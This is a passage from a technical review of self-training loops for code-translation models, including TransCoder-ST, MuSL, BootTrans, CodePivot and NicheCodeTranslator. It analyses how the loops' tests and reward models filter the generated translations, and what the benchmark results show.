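Online training cut the share of functions with no correct candidate among the 20 from 29.5% to 22.8%, so CA@20 rose by nearly 7 points. CA@1 rose by about 13 points. These figures support a more modest claim than Rozière and colleagues' conclusion that their method does much more than reorder the list of candidates. Unless many functions lost their correct candidates while others gained one, about half or more of the CA@1 gain came from functions that already had a correct candidate among the 20.

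The later offline rounds look even more like reordering. Nearly all the growth in CA@20 came in round one. Between rounds two and three, CA@20 did not rise, while CA@1 rose by 1.7 points. In round four both figures fell, so for some functions the model no longer produced a correct translation among its top 20, rather than just ranking it lower.

Even the rise in CA@20 does not prove that the model learned to write programs that were previously beyond it. Some correct translations may have ranked just below the original model's top 20, and self-training may have raised their probability just enough to bring them onto the list. Consistent with this, Rozière and colleagues describe the new solutions as ones to which the original model had not given a high probability. Drawing hundreds or thousands of samples from the original models would show whether they could already write these translations,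 but the study did not do this.

Rozière and colleagues also tried reordering the original models' candidates without any training. They generated EvoSuite tests for the benchmark's Java functions and moved the candidates that passed to the top of each list. Java to C++ rose from 79.8% to 80.3% and Java to Python from 52.7% to 54.4%, far less than with self-training. These gains understate what reordering could achieve, because the tests were a poor guide to the benchmark. Some had low mutation scores, and some contradicted the benchmark's own tests. A perfect selector working from the original models' lists of ten would have averaged 67.3%, slightly more than the online model achieved with its first candidate.

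A model trained from scratch on the verified pairs, without starting from TransCoder or DOBF, averaged 42.1%, well below the original models' 53.7%. From Java to C++, it reached only 54.3%, compared with TransCoder's 79.8%. The loop therefore depended heavily on what the original models had already learned from millions of unpaired functions on GitHub.

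## The MuSL experiment with a test writer that is trained too

In TransCoder-ST, only the translation model learned, while EvoSuite wrote the same kind of tests in every round. MuSL, which translates between C and CUDA, also trains the model that writes the tests. Ke and colleagues ran it for four rounds, and the number of verified pairs more than tripled. The share of C functions that the model translated correctly into CUDA at the first attempt rose from 56% to 85%. It is much less clear whether the tests became better at catching wrong translations, because they measured only how often the tests ran.

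In the conference version, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, Ke and colleagues report the same main results under the name QiMeng-MuPa.

### Two models and two losses

Ke and colleagues call their two models the Translator and the Tester. Both start from the same general-purpose model, either Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters or Llama 3 with 8 billion. One Translator handles both directions between C and CUDA, and one Tester handles both languages, because separate models for the two languages did worse.

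Each round has two steps.

1. The co-verify step is the joint check described earlier. If a translation y matches its source function x on all five of the Tester's inputs, called T, the triple (x, y, T) joins the training set.
2. In the co-evolve step, both models train on these triples.

The Translator trains as described earlier, by reading the generated translation and learning to reproduce the original. The Tester reads the same translation and learns to reproduce the tests that it wrote for the original. Its training minimises the loss

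L_test(φ) = −E[ Σⱼ log p(Tⱼ | T₁ … Tⱼ₋₁, y; φ) ]

where φ stands for the Tester's parameters, E is the average over all triples, and Tⱼ is the j-th token of the tests. The Translator's loss has the same form, with the tokens of x in place of those of T.

Suppose x is a CUDA function that squares every number in an array. The Translator writes a C version, the Tester writes five test arrays, and both versions give the same results on them. The Translator then learns to turn that C code into the original CUDA, and the Tester learns to write those five arrays when it reads the C code. Tests for one language become training examples for the other. Ke and colleagues wanted this mainly for CUDA, where examples are scarce.

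Programmers wrote the Translator's targets, but the Tester's targets are always its own earlier output, so it never learns from outside examples of good tests.

### More pairs in every round

The table shows how many pairs passed in each round. The last two rows come from runs in which Ke and colleagues kept one model at its starting version and trained only the other.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
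|---|---|---|---|---|
| C originals | 759 | 1,114 | 1,797 | 2,079 |
| CUDA originals | 2,459 | 3,947 | 6,456 | 8,484 |
| All pairs | 3,218 | 5,061 | 8,253 | 10,563 |
| All pairs, Tester frozen | 3,218 | 4,683 | 5,111 | 5,809 |
| All pairs, Translator frozen | 3,218 | 3,751 | 4,395 | 5,625 |

Of the 43,443 functions in the collection, the first round kept 7% and the fourth kept 24%. Functions originally written in CUDA passed about twice as often as those originally written in C (30% against 14% in round four). By then, four-fifths of the Translator's training examples were for translating C into CUDA, the direction the benchmark measures.

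Memorization may explain some of the growth in TransCoder-ST's pairs, but it is less likely in MuSL. MuSL's Translator trains only to reproduce the originals, so it never trains on the output it must produce in the next round.

Pass@1 rose gradually over the rounds and levelled off at the fourth, even though the fourth round had 28% more pairs than the third. Ke and colleagues stopped there, but MuSL's score might have fallen in a fifth or sixth round, as TransCoder-ST's did in its fourth.

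The models also trained for longer in later rounds, going through the data once in the first round, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth. The number of examples processed therefore grew about 13-fold, from 3,218 to 42,252, while the number of pairs grew only 3.3-fold. Some of the improvement across rounds may come from the extra training, and Ke and colleagues report no run that holds the amount of training fixed.

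### What the Translator gained

The benchmark is C-to-CUDA translation of 233 functions, each with five tests that GPT-4 wrote.

| Model | Compiles | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before | 72.10% | 56.24% | 80.90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, after MuSL | 95.71% | 85.15% | 97.00% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 68.24% | 56.12% | 74.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, after MuSL | 92.70% | 85.56% | 94.57% |
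| Qwen3 0.6B, before | 31.33% | 11.59% | 22.18% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, after training on MuSL's final pairs | 94.42% | 84.44% | 97.33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.26% | 80.28% | 94.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.98% | 82.23% | 97.63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.85% | 85.61% | 96.40% |

Much of the gain came from writing code that compiles. Before training, 78% of Qwen2.5-Coder's compiling translations also passed the tests. If that share had stayed the same while the share of translations that compiled rose to 95.71%, pass@1 would have reached 74.7%. By this estimate, compiling accounts for 18 of the 29 points gained, and for 20 of Llama 3's 29 points. Even a poor set of tests rejects code that doesn't compile, so this part of the gain hardly depended on how well the Tester chose its inputs. The rest required code that behaved correctly more often after compiling. The share of Qwen2.5-Coder's compiling translations that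 passed the tests rose from 78% to 89%.

Ke and colleagues stress that MuSL made small models perform as well as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest pass@1, but a score near 85% on 233 functions has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the order of the top models means little. The comparisons date from mid-2025 and don't show how MuSL would rank against current models.

Qwen3 has less than a tenth of Qwen2.5-Coder's parameters, but it scored within a point of the larger model after training on the pairs that model had produced. The finished data evidently provide most of the benefit, and another model can use them without going through the rounds itself. The result also suggests that the test functions are too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

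### Errors that did not go away

Ke and colleagues also sorted the errors that occurred when they ran each version's translations on the benchmark's 1,165 tests.

| Error | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 74 | 29 | 2 | 8 |
| Too few arguments in a call | 43 | 44 | 32 | 43 |
| Missing symbol, such as a semicolon | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
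| Ordinary function launched as GPU code | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate declaration or library clash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong argument type | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump past a variable's initialization | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 147 | 96 | 35 | 52 |

Undefined names and missing symbols almost disappeared, but calls with too few arguments were as common after the third round as before training. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also produced exactly 43 of these errors. This agreement between unrelated models suggests that a few awkward functions cause the errors, perhaps ones whose tests don't match the natural CUDA version. Unusable tests can't explain all 43, because DeepSeek-R1's pass@10 of 97.63% means that at most five functions, with 25 tests between them, could be impossible to pass.

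The design of the loop may explain the others. If a translation needs an argument that the original didn't have, its pair fails the check and is dropped from the data. The Translator then gets no correct examples of such translations, so an error it makes almost every time can persist through any number of rounds.

The table has little information on translations that run but return wrong results. Ke and colleagues define a category for mistakes in program logic, GPU block indices and shared memory, but give no counts for it.

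### What freezing one model changed

With the Tester frozen, pass@1 ended 5.72 points lower, or about 13 of the 233 functions. If that drop is measured from the final score of 85.15%, the Translator would still have made about four-fifths of its gain.

The trained Tester may have helped only because it let more data through. In the fourth round the full run had 10,563 pairs and the run with a frozen Tester had 5,809, so its Translator also got much less training. Ke and colleagues don't report training two Translators on equal numbers of pairs from the two runs, which could show whether the trained Tester's pairs were better or only more numerous.

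They conclude from the freezing runs that both models are necessary. The pair counts support mutual teaching less strongly than this suggests. A pair passes only if the translation is right and the tests work, so the gains from two independent improvements multiply. By round four, the count had grown 1.8-fold with the Tester frozen and 1.75-fold with the Translator frozen. Multiplying these gives about 3.2, close to the full run's 3.3-fold growth. The match is looser in the middle rounds, where the full run kept 7% fewer pairs (round two) and 18% more (round three) than multiplication predicts. Still, most of the jump to over 10,000 pairs can be explained by each model separately getting better at its own job.

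### Did the Tester get better at testing?

Ke and colleagues score the Tester by the share of functions for which all five of its inputs are valid:

VT = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[tᵢⱼ ∈ D(xᵢ)]

Here m is the number of functions, tᵢⱼ is the j-th input for function xᵢ, and D(xᵢ) is the set of that function's valid inputs. The term in square brackets is 1 if the input is valid and 0 otherwise, so one invalid input makes the function's score 0. In practice, an input counts as valid if the program runs on it.

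MuSL improved Qwen2.5-Coder by 68.90 points on this measure. The trained Tester beat GPT-4.1 by 25.64 points on C and 5.72 on CUDA. This progress is useful because a correct translation is discarded when its test is broken. In one failed test, for example, a function that transposes a 4 × 4 matrix received eight numbers instead of 16. A Tester that gets array lengths right causes fewer good pairs to be discarded.

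But the score doesn't measure how well the tests catch faults. A Tester that gave every function five arrays of zeros could get close to 100%, and those tests would miss most errors. The training loss doesn't reward catching faults either. When a test exposes a wrong translation, the results differ and the loop discards the whole triple, including the test, so the Tester learns only from tests that the translation passed.

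These definitions imply that the loop should favour lenient tests, though no experiment has shown this for MuSL. Suppose the Tester writes strict tests for half of the functions and weak tests for the other half. All of them run, but the strict tests reject every wrong translation and the weak ones reject only half. If half of the translations are correct, 50% of the strictly tested pairs and 75% of the weakly tested pairs pass. Weak tests then make up 60% of the Tester's training data, and the next Tester writes more of them. If 90% of the translations are correct, weak tests make up only 51% of the data. This bias is therefore strongest in early rounds and on hard functions, and it fades as the Translator improves. The loop should also favour common inputs, and this bias doesn't fade, because unusual inputs are harder to write correctly, so they fail to run more often and drop out of the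 data.

Some of the published tests do look lenient. One CUDA function raises the numbers in an array to a given power. Its `INCX` parameter sets the spacing between the numbers the function reads, so a value of 2 means every other number. The Tester varied the numbers and the power but set `INCX` to 1 in all five tests, so a translation that ignored the parameter would pass. The tests also give the output array room for only one result, although the function writes up to nine. Ke and colleagues print each array at its declared length, so the check probably compared only the first result.

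In the run with a frozen Translator, translations were no better in round four than in round one, yet 75% more pairs passed, so the counts can't settle the matter. The increase could come from more tests running or from tests getting easier. Validity on the benchmark functions rose by more than enough to explain the increase, so the tests need not have become easier, but the figures don't rule that out.

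The rising pass@1 is indirect evidence that the tests still helped. Without any filter, the Translator's score started to decline after two rounds, and it would probably have declined similarly if the tests had stopped rejecting wrong translations.

A direct measurement of the Tester would be better, but Ke and colleagues report neither a mutation score nor a count of the known errors it catches. Such a measurement would not be hard to make. In a master's thesis on testing GPU programs, Liu found that mutation testing can measure test quality. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends freezing a tester and trying it on new tasks and an independent pool of errors. For MuSL, researchers could collect wrong translations that the GPT-4 tests exposed and count how many each round's Tester catches.

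### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The functions and the tests both limit what MuSL's scores mean. The functions come from BabelTower, a 2022 collection of C and CUDA code. Ke and colleagues kept 233 of the 364 pairs it supplied. The functions are short, with 1.7 loops on average, and most do arithmetic on arrays or matrices.

The GPT-4 tests run 99% of the lines on average, which Ke and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. They also observe that such functions have few branches, so almost any input runs nearly every line. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests would catch a wrong index. One published input for a function that works on a grid has three rows and three columns, so a translation that confused the two dimensions would pass. The Tester did not write the benchmark's tests, but another language model did, also five at a time, so the two models' tests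 may miss the same errors.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) compared MuSL with several models on BabelTower and on 290 other C programs, some of them from programming contests. MuSL's pass@5 was 94% on BabelTower, ahead of the general-purpose Qwen-3-32B at 86%, but only 63% on the other programs, behind Qwen-3-32B at 72%.

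The new set favours Qwen-3-32B, because Mahmud and colleagues kept only programs for which that model had written at least five working CUDA versions. They were also promoting a rival system. But these facts don't easily explain the pattern among the other models. MuSL lost 31 points between the two sets, and CodeRosetta, another model specialized in this task, lost 26. The general-purpose models lost between 11 and 18, including two from developers unconnected with Qwen. Most likely, MuSL learned more about the kind of function in BabelTower than about translating C in general. The figures are rough, since OpenAI's o4-mini scored below the much older CodeLlama on both sets, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered its score.

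### Rewarding tests that find faults

A Tester could instead earn its reward by proving translations wrong. Researchers have so far tried this in code translation mostly without training the models. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents ACToR, which translates C into Rust with two agents. One agent revises the translation until it passes every current test, and the other then searches for new tests that the translation fails. ACToR translated 63 command-line programs averaging 473 lines, far longer than anything in BabelTower, and the translations passed over 90% of tests. ACToR doesn't train the underlying models, so they start each new program with the same level of skill.

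*Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) creates training data for C++ to CUDA translation through a dialogue between two models that also write unit tests. One prompt has a model modify the tests after it has read both programs' outputs. This can repair a broken test, but it can also remove the disagreement that showed the translation was wrong.

The clearest results on joint training concern writing programs from descriptions. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained a code writer and a test writer with opposing goals, using reinforcement learning. The code writer earns more when its programs pass more tests. The test writer's reward is

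R = α · validity + (1 − α) · difficulty

where validity is the share of its tests that run and expect the right answer, and difficulty is higher when more of the code writer's programs fail. The setting α = 1 rewards validity alone, which is close to what MuSL selects for. With that setting the test writer settled on trivial tests, and the code writer's rewards became inflated. With α = 0 training was unstable. An even balance worked best for both models.

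Wang and colleagues also measured correctness and fault detection separately, and found that one could rise while the other fell. For a 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct tests from 20.9% to 23.5% but lowered their mutation score from 42.6% to 36.3%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it slightly lowered correctness but raised the mutation score from 22.3% to 29.5%. MuSL's gain in validity is therefore weak evidence that its Tester catches more faults.

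Other systems also train the test writer. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trains the code writer and the test writer in turn, and rewards the test writer for telling good programs from bad ones. In *ACE* (2026), a single model alternates between solving problems and writing inputs meant to break the solutions, over several rounds of fine-tuning. *CURE* trains a code writer and a test writer together without reference programs, but it still relies on known correct tests, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out.

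In translation, the test writer only has to propose inputs, since the original program provides the expected outputs. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with a reference program, and the code writer did almost as well, averaging 56.6% instead of 57.0% across three benchmarks.

For C and CUDA, the harder problem is deciding which inputs are valid tests. A Tester rewarded for every disagreement would soon learn to supply arrays that are too short, since both programs would then read whatever lies next in memory and often return different results. It would also learn to find inputs like the 2.3 in the earlier example, where a tiny rounding difference separates an enormous number from infinity. MuSL's check of whether a program runs would accept both kinds of input. An adversarial version would need to check the original program more strictly first, for example with a tool that stops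 it when it reads outside an array. It would also need a rule for how much two decimal results may differ.

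## Continuous loops that use reinforcement learning

TransCoder-ST's offline version and MuSL translate the whole collection before each round of training. Several systems from 2026 instead update the model after every batch, using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for each output rather than a target to copy. TransCoder-ST's online version had already alternated between translating and training, and *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (NeurIPS 2025) had rewarded translations based on unit tests.

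A continuous loop updates the model after every batch, so the training data always come from the current model rather than from a version that is a whole round old. Reinforcement learning also lets the model learn from failed translations. In the averaging example, when the Python candidate `(a + b) / 2` fails a test, a supervised loop discards it, while reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to produce it again.

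### How GRPO turns test results into updates

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an output will score. GRPO needs no second model, because it compares each output with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. If the model writes G translations with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of translation i is

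Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Two other terms limit how far a single update can move the model and how far it can stray from a reference version.

If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a group of eight translations with two passes has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each passing translation gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases that advantages grow as the spread of rewards in a group shrinks.

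For code translation, this bias means that wrong translations that pass the tests can be reinforced most strongly. When only one of eight candidates passes, the program is usually hard, and a passing translation of a hard program is more likely to be wrong. Faulty tests also do more harm than in a supervised loop, which only discards a correct translation that fails one. GRPO trains the model to avoid that translation if other candidates pass.

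When all eight translations pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the tests. If the model translates a program correctly 5% of the time, all eight candidates fail about two-thirds of the time. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, which would reduce the chance that all of them fail to about 4%, but running 64 programs for every prompt takes a lot of compute.

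*DeepSeekMath* also compares the different kinds of loop, which is rare, though it does so on mathematics. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model at first did about as well as fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model, but later did clearly better. GRPO did better still, but its rewards came from a trained model instead of a simple check of the answer, so penalising failures may not explain all of the difference. GRPO made the model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k, so it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

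### Translations that become source programs

Wu and colleagues built BootTrans, a GRPO loop for Python, Java and C++ that starts with tested programs in Python only. Training on those programs alone would cover two of the six translation directions, so BootTrans covers the other four by reusing the model's verified translations as new source programs.

1. The seed pool holds 5,584 Python programs from a synthetic collection, with about eight tests each. Rules have already converted the tests into Java and C++.
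2. At each step, the loop fills its batch from a second pool, the exploration pool, which is empty at the start. Seed programs take any places left over.
3. The model writes eight translations of each source program into each of the other two languages.
4. A translation earns 1 if it compiles and passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
5. If the source was a seed program, one passing translation per language enters the exploration pool, along with the original tests. The pool has room for two batches and drops its oldest programs first.
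6. GRPO updates the model, and the loop returns to step 2.

Starting from a Java translation of a Python program, a model can practice translating Java to C++ and Java to Python, even though nobody supplied any Java code.

Easy directions produce more passes and could dominate the training, so Wu and colleagues also weight each direction. For a given source program, the weight of target language k is

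wₖ = R₋ₖ / (Rₖ + R₋ₖ),

where Rₖ is the number of passing translations in that language and R₋ₖ the number in the other target languages. If six Java translations and two C++ translations pass, C++ gets a weight of 0.75 and Java 0.25. The formula has an odd consequence when one language has no passes at all. Suppose five Java translations pass and no C++ ones do. Java's weight is then 0, and C++ gets the full weight of 1, but its eight identical failures all have an advantage of zero. The tests teach the model nothing about that program in either language, even though this is the most extreme case of the imbalance that the weights should correct.

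### Why only direct translations enter the pool

Wu and colleagues add only direct translations of seed programs to the pool, to prevent what they call semantic drift. A chain of translations can move further from the original at each step without failing a test. Suppose a seed program computes `(a + b) // 2` in Python, which rounds down. A Java translation with `(a + b) / 2` rounds towards zero, but it passes if no test has a negative odd sum. Translating the Java back into Python might give `int((a + b) / 2)`, which also passes. This version keeps the rounding error and also loses precision on very large integers, because it uses floating-point division. If each step preserved the behaviour of 90% of programs on untested inputs, only about 73% would still match their seeds after three steps.

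The rule also ensures that the loop returns to the seed programs. Each seed program can add two programs to the pool, and the loop empties the pool before it takes more seeds. If the added programs could add others, the first batch of seeds could keep the pool from ever emptying. Under the rule, a batch of seeds supplies at most two further batches, so the model can have written up to two-thirds of the source programs.

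The rule doesn't keep out errors from the first step, such as the Java rounding error. Wu and colleagues report no run without the rule, so it is a precaution rather than an experimental finding. Their published pseudocode omits the rule and adds passing translations from any source.

### What BootTrans gained

The main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose model. HumanEval-X has 164 problems in each language, with about seven tests per problem. TransCoder-Test is the set of GeeksforGeeks functions used for TransCoder. The table gives CA@1 in percent, and the two middle columns split the HumanEval-X average by source language.

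| Training | HumanEval-X | From Python | From Java or C++ | TransCoder-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.33 | 48.8 | 72.1 | 79.58 |
| Supervised, on larger models' translations | 64.74 | 54.9 | 69.7 | 78.18 |
| BootTrans without exploration | 70.73 | 63.4 | 74.4 | 82.88 |
| BootTrans without weighting | 72.16 | 63.4 | 76.5 | 83.19 |
| BootTrans | 74.70 | 67.1 | 78.5 | 84.70 |

Of the 10.4 points gained on HumanEval-X, 6.4 came from reinforcement learning on the Python seeds alone and 4.0 from adding the exploration pool. Without the pool, about three-quarters of the improvement was in the two directions that start from Python. The pool added about four points both to those directions and to the others, so practice with Java and C++ sources seems to have helped even translation from Python, which the seeds already covered.

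Training reduced the model's failures on HumanEval-X from 351 to 249. Misuse of library functions, which includes calls to functions that don't exist, accounted for 63 of the 102-failure reduction. Logical errors fell only from 74 to 54. Even a weak test suite rejects a call to a missing function, which may help explain why halving the number of tests left the average score unchanged. The trained model also makes some new mistakes, including a misuse of Python's `divmod`.

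The gains are smaller where the starting model already scores well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 68.50% to 83.84% on HumanEval-X but only from 88.22% to 89.24% on TransCoder-Test. The gains are also smaller on longer code. On a benchmark of whole classes, the trained Qwen3-1.7B still translated none of the Java classes into C++ correctly.

### Imitating larger models

The supervised row in the table gives results for a simpler alternative, training a model to copy correct translations by stronger models. This approach adapts MultiPL-T, which Cassano and colleagues used to improve models in OCaml and other less common languages. All of their translations came from one open model, StarCoderBase-15B, but training on them improved Code Llama models with 34 and 70 billion parameters as well as StarCoderBase itself, so the teacher doesn't need to be stronger than the model being trained.

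Wu and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning with stronger teacher models. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B translated the BootTrans seed programs into Java and C++, and the passing translations yielded 28,570 training pairs. One pass of fine-tuning on these pairs raised Qwen3-1.7B's HumanEval-X score by only 0.4 points and lowered its TransCoder-Test score by 1.4 points.

These averages combine gains and losses. Python to Java rose by almost 10 points on HumanEval-X, while Java to Python fell by 8.5 and C++ to Python by 4.9. Both directions into Python also fell on TransCoder-Test. BootTrans without exploration was not trained to translate into Python, yet its scores there held steady or rose. A likely explanation is that imitation teaches a model to write code as other models do and weakens some of its own skills, whereas reinforcement learning only changes how often it writes each of the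 programs it already produces.

On this data, learning from its own attempts helped the small model far more than copying correct answers. The exploration pool can't be the main reason, because reinforcement learning without it still beat imitation by six points on HumanEval-X. But the comparison changes several things at once: who wrote the translations, whether failed attempts affect training, and whether the data are updated as the model learns. It also does not test repeated supervised rounds, in which Qwen3-1.7B would train on its own passing translations, translate the programs again, and train again. Wu and colleagues did not run such a loop, so its score might fall anywhere between those of imitation and reinforcement learning.

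Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a gain either. Wu and colleagues also adapted CoTran, which trains one model to translate and another to translate back. It scored 64.03% on HumanEval-X, slightly below the untrained model. They blame its reward, which favours any translation the second model can turn back into the original, even if that translation computes the wrong result.

### When imitation has to come first

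Imitation works much better when a model initially fails almost every task. *CodePivot* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to translate Python into nine other languages. The model began with a pass@1 of 3.56%. At that rate, all eight translations in a group would fail about three-quarters of the time, giving GRPO little training signal. Li and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 verified Claude Sonnet 4 translations per language, which raised pass@1 to 51.96%. GRPO then raised it to 64.67%.

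They also changed the reward so that a translation earns partial credit. If it passes a share x of the tests, it earns

(1 − λ⁻ˣ) / (1 − λ⁻¹),

where λ is a constant greater than 1. With λ = 10, for example, passing half of the tests earns 0.76. This is meant to help the model progress from useless programs to nearly correct ones. An all-or-nothing reward reached 60.56% from the same starting point, and a reward equal to x reached 61.26%, so partial credit helped noticeably only when it was generous. The largest benefit was in Haskell, the weakest language, where pass@1 reached 35.33% instead of 28.00%. The reward assumes that a translation passing some tests has the main logic right, but a function that always returns `false` can also pass half of its tests.

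Like BootTrans, CodePivot starts from Python, but it never reuses translations as sources. The model still improved in directions it wasn't trained on, such as Java to Rust. In a separate supervised comparison, 20,000 pairs with Python sources beat 160,000 pairs covering all directions, by 53.85% to 48.02%. This seems to conflict with the benefit of BootTrans's exploration pool, but memorisation may explain the result. Li and colleagues made the larger set by recombining the same programs, so each target appeared about eight times as often in training. BootTrans's model has no fixed targets to memorise because it writes new translations each time.

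### Replacing the tests with a reward model

Running tests during training requires a working compiler and test set-up for every language, and one slow or broken set-up can delay the whole loop. Yuki and colleagues wanted to train on 25 languages, which gives 600 translation directions. In August 2026 they presented NicheCodeTranslator, which runs the tests beforehand and trains a reward model to predict which translations would pass.

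They first had the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters write 10.7 million translations, and ran the tests on all of them. A translation that passed every test counted as good, and one that passed fewer than a set share counted as bad. The reward model, a larger Qwen3.5 model, then learned from 717,083 pairs of a good translation y⁺ and a bad one y⁻. Its loss for each pair is

log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))),

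where r is the score it gives. The loss is 0.69 when both get the same score and 0.05 when the good one scores three points higher. GRPO then trained the 4B and 9B models on these scores without running any code.

Because the method tests 10.7 million translations in advance, its training loop never waits for a compiler. This does not reduce the total amount of testing, at least at this scale, since the four training runs (two models, each with and without written reasoning) needed only about 400,000 scores between them.

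On HumanEval-X++, which extends HumanEval-X to 25 target languages, average pass@1 without written reasoning rose from 45.08% to 58.29% for the 4B model and from 52.42% to 66.04% for the 9B model. The 9B model's individual results were very uneven.

| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perl | 9.2% | 67.8% |
| Ruby | 29.9% | 86.8% |
| Lua | 26.7% | 76.4% |
| Julia | 40.5% | 78.9% |
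| OCaml | 32.0% | 35.1% |
| Ada | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| Racket | 29.5% | 27.0% |

The biggest gains seem to come more from fixing the form of the output than from learning a language. Ruby is widely used, yet only 2.3% of the labelled Ruby translations were good, compared with 43.5% for Julia. The number of translations that failed to compile fell by 1,684, a drop equal to more than half of the 3,129 additional successes. Results barely changed or got worse for OCaml, Ada and Racket, where the models probably lack knowledge of the language.

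HumanEval-X++ uses the same rules as the training data to convert function headers and tests, so learning that format raises a model's score. On CodeScope, a benchmark of complete programs with separate tests, the 4B model gained only 0.9 points and the 9B model only 2.0 without written reasoning, compared with 5.6 and 6.6 points with it. Yuki and colleagues ran each experiment once.

The reward model adds a source of error. It learns from test results, so it can learn to reward mistakes that the tests miss, and it can also misjudge translations that the tests would judge correctly. GRPO then reinforces the translations that the reward model overrates. Yuki and colleagues guard against the crudest errors by giving the lowest reward to answers that are very short or contain no code, but they don't report how often the reward model is right.

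NicheCodeTranslator's reward model may be weakest where accuracy matters most, on translations that are almost correct. Its training data excluded translations that passed many but not all of the tests, which are the most likely to contain a subtle mistake such as wrong rounding. The reward model also learned only from translations by the untrained models, so it may become less accurate as training changes their outputs. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this problem by retraining its reward model on newer outputs, whereas NicheCodeTranslator keeps its reward model fixed for all 100 training steps. Reward model errors could have caused Racket's decline, but a single run can't show that.

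### Where specialised training still pays

Several of these small models beat much larger general ones. CodePivot's 7B model scored 64.67% on its Python benchmark, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (59.33%), GPT-4.1 (51.67%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (50.59%). But Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 65% of translations into Rust and only 20% into C++, even though C++ has far more public code. Many of those failures were probably caused by the way programs had to read their input, and CodePivot's model was trained with the same set-up. In a similarly odd result from Wu and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 11 points lower on TransCoder-Test than the 1.7B model from the same family.

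The clearest recent evidence for specialised training comes from ArkTS, the language of Huawei's HarmonyOS phones, which has little public code. In *Beyond Code Translation*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared models on translating 200 Java functions into ArkTS. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 16 billion parameters reached a pass@1 of 67% to 70%, roughly three times their original scores. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen3 model scored 30% to 36%.

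The training data were 1,752 pairs of descriptions and code from the official ArkTS documentation, not the models' own translations. The result therefore shows the value of knowing a rare language, but the experiment did not test whether a self-training loop could teach it.

A general model can also close much of the gap if it receives the compiler's error messages. Ma and colleagues had Claude Code, a general coding agent, convert 14 whole Android apps and fix its own compilation errors. Human reviewers scored its apps 74.1 out of 100 on average for correct behaviour, compared with 80.0 for Ma and colleagues' own system. That system also relies on a general Claude model to plan and translate, and uses the small fine-tuned model only to repair ArkTS syntax.

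*Beyond Code Pairs* similarly reports that, in tests on Fortran to C++ and C++ to CUDA, a fine-tuned 7B model beat larger proprietary systems at producing code that compiles. The general models in the CodePivot and ArkTS function tests date from 2025 or earlier, so those results probably overstate the advantage of specialised models over current general ones. The case for specialised training is strongest for languages with little public code, and for companies that want to run a small model on their own machines. It is weakest for short functions in Python, Java and C++, which general models already translate well.

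## Comparisons that weaken or strengthen the check

Some studies train the same model several times and change only the check, which comes closest to showing what the check contributes. In code translation, a loop that tests behaviour keeps improving for longer than one that doesn't, but weakening the tests has lowered scores by only one or two points on average. Only the MuSL comparison covers several rounds, and it compares tests with no tests rather than strong tests with weak ones. Nobody has shown whether stricter tests would delay or prevent a late decline like TransCoder-ST's.

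### MuSL without its tests

Ke and colleagues ran two looser versions of MuSL, one trained on every translation, right or wrong, and the other on every translation that compiled. Both did better than full MuSL in the early rounds. After two rounds they began to decline gradually, while full MuSL, which uses tests, improved until the fourth round.

The looser versions had far more data, since all 43,443 functions could enter the first round with no filter, whereas MuSL's tests kept 3,218. Wrong translations into C can still be useful at this stage because the target is always a real CUDA program, so the model still practises writing well-formed CUDA. Much of MuSL's total gain came from writing code that compiles.

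That benefit ends once the model can write CUDA that compiles. If a CUDA function multiplies two arrays and the generated C version adds them, training on this pair teaches the model to translate addition into multiplication. The faulty C compiles, so it passes a compile check, which would explain why the compile-only version also declined.

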